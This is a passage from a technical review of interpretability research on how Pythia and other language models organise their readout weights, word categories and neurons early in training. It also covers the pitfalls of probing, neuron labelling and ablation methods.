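In all three Pythia models, one stretch stood out most, from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. But six curves that each rise and fall will sometimes peak together by chance. The researchers therefore shifted each curve in time by a separate random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and recalculated the score. They did this 200 times. The p-value is

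p = (1 + number of shifted versions that scored at least as high) / 201

In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, no shifted version matched the real score, which gives p = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shifts. In Pythia-6.9B, about seven shifted versions matched it (p = 0.04). In OLMo 2, the most unusual stretch ran from step 9,000 to step 28,000, which is 1% to 3% of the model's main training phase. About 23 shifted versions matched that score (p = 0.12), so the OLMo 2 result is compatible with an early reorganisation but doesn't establish one.

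The result for Pythia-6.9B is also weaker than it looks. The p-values appear to apply to a single stretch, but the researchers picked the most unusual of about two dozen. When they repeated the analysis on 400 random resamples of the features, only 222 gave the same stretch, and 134 gave a much later one, from step 9,000 to 28,000.

The general timing matters more than the exact boundaries, because Pythia's checkpoints are far enough apart that the evidence for the whole period comes from two intervals. Simpler measurements that don't use a dictionary put the largest movement of the readout's main directions slightly earlier, in the interval that ends at step 256 or step 512. The safest conclusion is that Pythia's readout changes most between steps 128 and 2,000.

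This timing hardly depends on how the researchers set up the dictionary, since 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same stretch. But the percentages of features that persist or fade reflect the dictionary at least as much as the model. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that persist throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending on the dictionary's size and penalty. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded, but this share fell to 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onward.

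### Words of one kind end up close together

The dictionary shows when the change happens but not what the rows learn. The gradient calculation suggests that the rows of words that occur in similar contexts move in similar directions, because each step moves the row of the token that came next toward the hidden state before it.

He and colleagues tested this with WordNet, a database that sorts words into broad categories such as animals, foods and verbs of motion. For each of 35 categories, they trained a probe on two thirds of Pythia-160M's readout rows to pick out the words in the category, and tested it on the rest. They scored it by

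balanced accuracy = (share of the category's tokens accepted + share of all other tokens rejected) / 2

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a category has 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, a probe that rejects every token is right 99.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

The median balanced accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training. The researchers counted a category as decodable once its accuracy stayed at or above 55%, and at least 5 points above its value at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row. Of the 35 categories, 19 became decodable at step 256, and all were decodable by step 1,000.

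Words in one category may also have similar frequencies or lengths, which could make them easy to pick out without any knowledge of meaning. Three comparisons addressed this:

- A probe that received only each token's frequency, length, type, leading space and row length did well on some categories early on. From step 512, the median accuracy of the probes on the readout rows was higher.
- The researchers replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on the same properties.
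- They shuffled the category labels among tokens with matching properties.

By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories did better than 95% of both the random and the shuffled sets, and by step 1,000 all of them did. This threshold is rough because each category had only 20 sets of each kind.

A subtler problem is that "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, so training the probe on one could help it recognise the other. This affected 37% of the category tokens in the test sets. When the researchers kept all variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split, the early rise stayed the same and the final median fell only to 84%. However, the category for relation nouns stayed at 50% throughout, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512, but the researchers did not repeat the comparisons with random and shuffled sets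 for that model.

Two theoretical results may explain the order in which categories form. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, analysed a simplified model whose word vectors come to reflect the singular value decomposition of a table of which words follow which contexts. Patterns with larger singular values form sooner, much as in the linear networks described earlier. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) derives a similar sequence for older, simpler word models, which learn one group of directions after another. Neither result covers a full transformer, so they make the order plausible but don't predict when any category forms in Pythia.

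### Distances between all the words

A category probe needs only one direction that separates some words from the rest. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used a stricter test in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, checking whether the distances between words match what people know about them. They studied the input vectors and readout rows of Pythia-12B at 153 checkpoints and of OLMo-7B at 186.

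Their method compares two lists of distances between the same pairs of words, one from the model and one from another source, such as human ratings of how similar two words are. It uses Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in the opposite order) / all comparisons

Suppose people rate "cup" as closest to "mug", less close to "plate" and furthest from "idea", while the model also ranks "mug" first but puts "idea" before "plate". Two of the three pairwise comparisons agree and one doesn't, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

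In Pythia, the match with human similarity ratings nearly reached its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The match with grammatical groupings, such as parts of speech and classes of verbs, peaked around 15% of the way through training and then declined slightly. OLMo-7B gave similar results, except that its match with parts of speech kept rising.

These dates are later than those for the WordNet categories, but the two results are compatible because animal words can share one direction by step 1,000 while their distances from each other and from all other words are still changing. By the end of training, the distances between Pythia's input vectors reflected similarity (a correlation of 0.56), as between "car" and "truck", far better than relatedness (0.21), as between "car" and "road".

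The vectors for common words settled first. An input vector receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the batch, so the vector for "the" changes at every step, while a rare word's vector changes only occasionally. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 ended training with distances unrelated to their random starting values. Each occurrence moved a rare word's vector more than a common word's, but not by enough to make up for occurring less often.

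Function words such as "of" also settled before nouns and verbs. These words are among the most frequent, so Papadimitriou and Prince could not tell whether grammar or frequency was responsible. The matched comparisons in the WordNet study show that frequency alone doesn't explain the word categories in Pythia-160M, but they don't resolve the question for function words.

Change continued well after the 15% mark. The word pairs that moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits" or "neutrino" and "neutrinos". Early training thus organises the vocabulary broadly, and much of the detail for rarer words develops later.

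### Subject number before the outputs show it

The main test of the delay used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", made by combining 20 nouns, each in singular and plural form, with eight phrases. He and colleagues applied the subject-number probe described earlier to the last hidden states of Pythia-6.9B. They tested the probe only on nouns it had not been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.

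By step 512, the probe was almost perfect, while the model chose the right verb only half the time. The comparison probes on the prompt's tokens and on random vectors stayed near 50%. The table gives results at step 512 for a simpler type of probe that the researchers used on a wider range of tasks.

| Model | Subject and verb separated by | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 512 |
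|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | one of eight fixed phrases | 60% | 93% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | a more varied phrase | 43% | 95% | 49% |
| Pythia-1B | one of eight fixed phrases | 45% | 97% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | a more varied phrase | 53% | 98% | 48% |
| Pythia-1B | a clause, as in "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% |

By step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, the models' own choices had improved on the sentences with a phrase. The delay was therefore real but brief, though the public checkpoints can't show exactly how long it lasted.

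The readout may use subject number even when accuracy is 50%. In the set with eight fixed phrases, the noun just before the verb is always singular. A model that relied mainly on this noun would choose "is" every time and reach exactly 50% accuracy, even if a plural subject slightly raised the score of "are". The 22% in the last row also suggests that Pythia-1B was matching the verb to the nearer noun. Accuracy depends only on which verb scores higher, so it can't distinguish a missing signal from one that a stronger signal outweighs. Comparing the average difference between the two verbs' scores for plural subjects with that for singular subjects would show which it was.

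The delay doesn't occur in every task. When the choice was between "herself" and "himself", the probe was only 63% accurate at step 512, and the probe and the model's own choices then improved together. In a task about who gave something to whom, the probe already scored 93% at step 0, so most of the early gap there can't come from learning.

Some gaps remained at the end of training. Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb after clauses like the one in the table only 75% of the time, although the probe was perfect. Even 75% overstates the model's ability, because the test compares just two verbs. The right verb was never the model's top prediction among all tokens.

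### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The direction the probe finds might be a by-product of having a plural noun in the text, or it might mainly affect the scores of other words.

An experiment on Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives better evidence that readout features are used. With their dictionary, He and colleagues found the eight readout features that most favoured the right verb when the final readout scored the step-1,000 hidden states. On prompts not used to select them, accuracy was 90% with all features, 49% with those eight removed, and 94% with only those eight kept. Removing eight comparable random features instead gave 93%.

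That result comes from pairing early hidden states with a late readout, a combination that never occurs in training. But the researchers also removed the same eight directions from the hidden states and scored the result with the model's own step-1,000 readout. Accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the directions made up at most 1% of the hidden states' length. The model's own choices therefore clearly depended on these directions by step 1,000. The researchers did not run this test at step 512, where the gap between probe and outputs was widest.

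The delay may also affect neuron ablations. Apart from normalisation, a neuron directly changes a token's score by a_i (c_i · w_v), so if the row w_v doesn't yet respond to what the neuron adds, ablating the neuron will barely change the score. The German detectors in Pythia-70M were at their best around step 512, and ablating most of them did not noticeably change the loss. An immature output matrix may partly explain this, but that is a guess, because He and colleagues did not study single neurons.

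### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

If only the readout lags behind, a later readout should predict text better from an early hidden state. He et al. tested this on Wikipedia text in nine languages by applying the readouts of 32 checkpoints to Pythia-1B's hidden states. The table shows how much the best readout for each language lowered the loss.

| Language | Share of predictions | Gain for step-256 hidden states | Gain for step-512 hidden states |
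|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.3% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Korean | 16.8% | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Thai | 12.8% | 2.54 | 0.22 |
| All nine, with one shared readout | 100% | 1.50 | 0.15 |

A gain of 1.50 multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 4.5, while a gain of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.05. The large overall figure comes almost entirely from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data, which is about 97% English. For step-256 hidden states, the step-1,000 readout was best overall but raised the loss on English by 0.73. Tokens in rare scripts seldom come next in the training text, so training has rarely moved their rows toward the right hidden states. This would explain the pattern, but only one of the languages uses the Latin alphabet, so the study can't separate the effect of script from that of the amount of training text or the way the text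 splits into tokens.

For subject–verb agreement, none of the later, intermediate readouts got more than about half of the choices right from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states at step 512, even though the probe was nearly perfect. The hidden states encoded subject number, but not in a direction that any of those readouts used to choose between "is" and "are". An immature readout therefore can't fully explain the delay, because the hidden states also had to change before the model's output could reflect what the probe found.

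At step 1,000, swapping in the final readout did seem to help. Pythia-1B chose the right verb 80% of the time with its own readout and 92.5% with the final one, using the same hidden states. The researchers then rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. A rotation keeps the length of every row and the angles between rows, so it preserves everything the final readout has learned about how words relate to each other. But accuracy fell to 57%, well below the 80% with the model's own readout.

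The gain thus depended on the exact directions of the final rows, not on their relations to one another. The rotation is a harsh test, because it fits tens of thousands of rows at once and can easily turn the small difference between "are" and "is" away from the direction that matters. Even so, this result makes the swap weak evidence that the readout was limiting subject-verb agreement at step 1,000. The gains on ordinary text are more robust, since early hidden states still worked better with a later readout after the same kind of rotation.

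### Speeding up the readout

Swaps compare saved checkpoints once training is over. To change how the readout develops during training, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three of these models started from the same weights and differed only in the readout's learning rate. In the table, turnover is the change in the features' decoder norms from one checkpoint to the next.

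| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step of greatest turnover | Gap closed by step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier. At step 128, the loss of the model with the fastest readout was 1.20 lower than the normal model's and 2.08 lower than that of the model with the slowest readout, but the three losses were nearly equal by the end of training.

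The swap results were consistent with this. In the slowest model, the readout from step 512 lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91, and the reduction remained after rotation. In the fastest model, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own readout. Since halving the warm-up in the fourth model left the feature timing unchanged, the learning rate of the readout seems to matter more than the end of warm-up.

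These runs show that the readout's learning rate can cause or shorten the delay, at least in one small setting with a single run per condition. The readout makes up about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so changing its learning rate may have a much smaller effect in larger models. The hidden states also differed between the runs, because the readout determines the gradients reaching every earlier layer.

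The gap in the table concerns token frequency, not grammar. The probe had to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and the researchers compared its accuracy with how often the model's top prediction fell in the correct class. After step 1,024, the models' own predictions overtook the probe, so the probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on what the hidden states could support. It remains untested whether a faster readout would also make subject–verb agreement appear sooner.

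## What looking at activations misses

Most of the studies so far begin with activations. Researchers find out what a neuron responds to and then check whether the model depends on it. In 2023, one group instead started by recording every weight change in several small models during training. They then looked for the text that had caused the largest changes, and only after that examined the neurons.

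### Tracing weight changes to training text

The models had three layers and trained on Wikipedia text (WikiText2) in batches of 20 passages. A gradient step adds up the contributions of all the passages in a batch, so the researchers could split every weight change into 20 parts:

Δw = Δw_1 + Δw_2 + … + Δw_20

Storing these parts took 882 gigabytes, even without the input vectors and the readout. The researchers had earlier tried using whole batches, but found no recognisable link between a weight change and the text that caused it.

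At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest changes, or about 0.13% of the weights. For each weight, they gathered the passages behind its large changes and calculated for every token

ratio = share of the token in these passages / share of the token in all training text

Ranking tokens by this ratio produced very rare words, while ranking them by count produced "the" and the comma. The researchers therefore took tokens that occurred at least 20 times, kept the 100 with the highest ratios, and chose the three most common. This method linked one weight to sports terms such as "finals" and "slam". Weights with clear links often shared a column of a weight matrix, so the researchers pooled the text for each column and treated the column as a neuron.

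They then ablated a neuron by setting its weights to zero and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. Neuron 96, in the second matrix of the last MLP block, had "war" among its tokens. In 232 cases the model predicted "war" before the ablation, after it, or both, and in 130 of these (56%) the prediction changed. It usually changed to "war", so the neuron normally made that prediction less likely. But its activations on "war" looked ordinary and closely overlapped with those of a neighbouring neuron. The researchers concluded that they would not have found the neuron from activations alone.

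This conclusion is less secure than the ablation result. A neuron that affects the prediction of "war" does so at the token before it, such as "the", but the comparison seems to use activations on "war" itself. The inspection may also have used activations from the wrong unit. The researchers number units separately for the two matrices of each block and count 1,200 in total, but three blocks of 200 neurons contain only 600. The other 600 must be entries of the blocks' outputs. The weight changes for number 96 came from a column of the second matrix, which holds one neuron's output weights, but the activations may have come from entry 96 of the output instead of that neuron.

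The ablation also changed 57% of the predictions involving "film" and 53% of those involving "song". Neuron 96 may be polysemantic, or removing any neuron from such a small model may disturb many predictions. Ablating random neurons would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

Their method linked text to 46 units, but ablations supported the links for only 23, all in the last block. Ablating neuron 156 in the first block changed predictions involving 330 tokens, but the method had identified only eight of them: "american", a symbol and six numbers. Across the units it selected in the first block, the method had identified about 2% of the affected tokens. Early neurons affect predictions mostly through later layers, which makes their effects harder to trace to particular words. The researchers also found no way to connect weight changes in attention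 heads to what the heads do.

### Would the output weights have shown it?

Looking for an effect like that of neuron 96 can take much less work and require only the final weights. As with the German neuron L3N669, the products c · w_v of its output weights and the tokens' readout rows show which tokens it promotes and which it suppresses. Neuron 96 is in the last block, so no later layer can change what it adds. "War" would probably have appeared among the tokens it suppresses most, but the researchers did not try this method.

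A polysemantic neuron produces a mixed list, however. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate the mixture with the help of

kurtosis = average of [(z_v − mean) / standard deviation]⁴

where z_v is the neuron's effect on token v. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron affects one token out of 100 and leaves the others alone, the kurtosis is 98. Their method looks for directions close to the neuron's weights that have a high kurtosis, masks the tokens it has found, and repeats the search 50 times.

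One test of the directions found in input weights used a language model to write texts that match a direction's description and texts that don't. The neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts for 46% to 71% of directions, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. In direct comparisons, descriptions of whole neurons built from these directions also won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activations.

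In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and was highest in the middle and final layers. This fits the failure on neuron 156, since first-layer weights may have little readable connection to the vocabulary. The method is also limited at the first checkpoints, where the readout rows are still close to random.

### A different meaning in every collection of text

The most common way to inspect a unit is to read the texts on which it is most active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for entries of BERT's last hidden state, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. They call these entries neurons, although the entries don't belong to an MLP block. For entry 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described events,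 and those from novels described people taking out documents and business cards.

Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen it.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one entry | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

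On average, an entry had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions seemed just as meaningful as entries, so a readable list doesn't show that a unit has a special role in the model. MLP neurons might be more meaningful than random directions, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to the geometry of the hidden states. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to come from one cluster. That cluster differs between collections because each collection occupies its own region. A few unusual sentences also recur, such as a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top sentences for 56 entries. But the illusion remained when the most unusual 10% of Quora sentences were left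 out.

Some meanings were consistent across all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection by an entry's value, split it into fifths, and counted the tokens in each fifth. For 1.6% of entry-token pairs, the token became steadily more common from the lowest fifth to the highest in all four collections, or steadily rarer in all four. This would almost never happen by chance.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons tied to a single next token may not be subject to the illusion, especially if the texts that activate them most come from several parts of a mixed collection like the Pile. The German detectors in Pythia-70M have not been tested in a comparable way, because all the text used to find them came from the European Parliament.

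### Moderate and negative values

Lists of top texts also leave out nearly everything a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They ablated its units one at a time, recorded the effect I(x) on the prediction for each image x, and calculated

top impact = Σ |I(x)| over the most activating images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

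| Images with the highest activations | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 of 50,000 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little. Lower activations can also have a different meaning. One unit responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

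*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models. A single neuron's activations for different concepts tend to fall in different ranges, each with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Intervening only within a range centred on one concept's mean activation can therefore alter that concept while disturbing the others less.

In gated MLP blocks, activations can also be strongly negative, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats each neuron as two features, one per sign. When strongly active, the two features respond to nearly perpendicular input directions and push the hidden state in opposite directions. A list of the neuron's highest activations shows only the positive one. Pythia's neurons have no gate, but Kong and colleagues found that their negative pre-activations still matter for grammar.

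The contrast defined at the start uses all activation values, but it can still miss a neuron's response when positive and negative activations cancel. Suppose a gated neuron's activation is 1 on German nouns, −1 on equally many German verbs, and 0 on all English words. Its contrast between the languages is 0, even though its activations separate them perfectly. Plotting the activation distribution for each language would reveal the separation.

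### Labels that fail when tested

Nobody can read the texts that most activate each neuron when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read them for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron and used the label to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

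Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached. They measured

precision = share of inputs matching the label on which the neuron is active

recall = share of inputs activating the neuron that match the label

The neuron labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored 0. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. Among these labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did no better.

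Much of this is due to how the ten excerpts were chosen. Five contained the neuron's highest activations and five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons. For example, they gave it "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the activations of neurons labelled as responding to years or other numbers with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from these neurons, it should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as replacing those of random neurons.

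Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. Choosing neurons this way is similar to choosing them by their contrast, so the failure came mainly from the labels. Changing the model's answers still took hundreds of neurons.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports one. Scaling one neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most examples. The researchers chose this neuron for its estimated effect on the output, not its label, so the result doesn't show that a neuron's label predicts its effect.

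Automated labelling has improved since 2023. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reviews methods that also use information about what a unit promotes. Another method it reviews sorts a unit's strongly activating texts into five groups and labels each group separately, which suits polysemantic neurons better. *NeuronScope* (2026) is designed for polysemantic neurons and scores labels by correlation on held-out text.

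*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why the choice of score still matters, using the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Recall gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal", and precision gives one to both "pet" and "dog". None of these scores can show that the model uses the neuron, and neither can an accurate probe or a German detector's high F1.

### Problems specific to early checkpoints

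*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a test from earlier research, under which a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after someone randomises the model's weights. Researchers studying early training can easily run this test because the step 0 checkpoint, whose weights are still random, is public.

Many methods would struggle to distinguish learned features from those in a randomly initialized network. In the first layer, a neuron's input depends mostly on the current token, so the ten texts that most activate a randomly initialized neuron may all contain the same word. An annotator would reasonably call that neuron a detector for the word. Sparse dictionaries find interpretable features in random networks for much the same reason.

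A neuron's role can also change during training, so a label written for the final model may be wrong at step 512. Selecting neurons at a single checkpoint adds the same distortion that may affect the trigrams tied to L3N669. Even if contrasts only fluctuated at random, neurons chosen for high contrast at the end of training would seem to have developed gradually, and those chosen at step 512 would seem to fade. Selecting neurons separately at each checkpoint, and measuring them on text not used to select them, avoids mistaking this effect for learning.

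Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers a way to tell real changes from noise. He reads Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, from the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each construct, he generates prompts in which the surrounding code varies as it does in ordinary programs. He then takes each neuron's activation on these prompts and subtracts its mean activation when the same token appears in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. This gives a profile with one number per neuron.

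Wilam draws the prompts twice and measures the distance between the two profiles:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

If their cosine similarity is 0.98, the noise level d is 0.2. Profiles from two checkpoints with a cosine similarity of 0.92 are 0.4 apart, or twice the noise. When neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than d, we can't use the data to date a change to the interval between them.

Wilam's profiles give activations in units of each neuron's ordinary spread, but he also keeps the raw differences because the spread changes during training. A contrast can likewise double because the difference in means has doubled or because the standard deviation has halved, and the neuron's signal has grown only in the first case.

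### What an ablation measures

Ablation avoids many of these errors, but its result depends on what replaces the activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several replacements by ablating a random half of the units inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. Before ablation, the model's top prediction was right 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when each unit was set to its most common value, 50% with its mean, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with values from random inputs. The last method does so much damage partly because it gives later layers unusual combinations of values.

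These units have no nonlinear function and mostly vary around zero, so zero and the mean are nearly the same. For an MLP neuron they can differ greatly. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacements on one scale. Take two matched inputs, and let m be the midpoint between the neuron's two activations and Δ the partner's activation minus the input's own. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

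λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the partner's signal. The invented neuron from the first section has a mean activation of 0.5 on German and 0.1 on English. Applying the formula to these means gives:

| Replacement value | Dose on German text | Dose on English text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of both languages, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| English mean, 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
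| Zero | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Setting the neuron to zero overshoots its English value on German text and strengthens its language signal on English text, so it doesn't remove the signal. If the neuron's average activation drifts during training, zero ablation also gives a different dose at each checkpoint, which makes its effects hard to compare. Quirke and colleagues avoided this problem by setting L3N669 to its average activation on English text, which keeps the dose on German text near −1.

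Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. Researchers have often seen later units appear to take over when they remove an earlier one, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied it in four finished chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

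E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope γ that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. For example, if own is 1 and γ is −1.5, the later unit contributes −0.5 in the intact model, which counts against the answer. When an ablation removes the earlier signal, the unit contributes 1 in favour of the answer. The unit was already opposing the earlier signal before the ablation, so it only looks like a backup that has just switched on.

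The straight line is more consistent with this account than a switch would be, and it predicted fairly well the results at doses left out of the fit. The large share of opposing units may not be typical, because the researchers included only units whose output weights strongly affect words for truth or falsehood. They also didn't study early checkpoints. If opposing units develop during training, the effect of ablating a neuron could shrink while its own contribution stays the same.

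### Checking a claim about an early neuron

The table lists controls for testing a claim such as "this neuron in Pythia-70M detects German at step 512." Some come from Wilam's method, and others follow from the errors above.

| Control | How to apply it | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Measure the contrasts of all 12,288 neurons at step 0 | Many neurons already have contrasts this high |
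| Shuffled labels | Assign "German" and "English" to the texts at random many times, and record the highest contrast in the model each time | The real contrast is below the 95th percentile of these values |
| Other text | Test the neuron on novels and news, and on Dutch and French | The contrast disappears, or other languages activate the neuron equally |
| Same token, other role | Compare the German article "die" with the English verb "die" | The neuron is equally active on both |
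| Full range | Plot all pre-activations, including negative ones | Only a handful of texts produce the difference |
| Second draw | Repeat the measurement on new texts at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 | The checkpoints differ no more than the two draws do |
| Use by the model | Replace its German activations with its English mean, alone and together with the other detectors, and do the same to equally many random neurons | The loss on German rises no more than it does for random neurons |

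Recording the highest contrast in each shuffle matters because the claim came from searching the whole model. A single neuron picked in advance would need a much smaller contrast to pass the test.

These failures aren't equally serious. Wilam requires only two of his nine checks before reading a profile. The real result must exceed both the result from shuffled labels and the result from two halves of the same set of prompts. The other seven checks limit what one may claim. A neuron that also responds to Dutch may still distinguish German and Dutch from English. A neuron that passes every check except the last separates the languages, but there is no evidence that the model relies on it.

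Neuron indices don't match across runs with different random seeds, so researchers can compare only how many German detectors each run has at step 512, how well these detectors separate the languages, and how much ablating them all together raises the loss.
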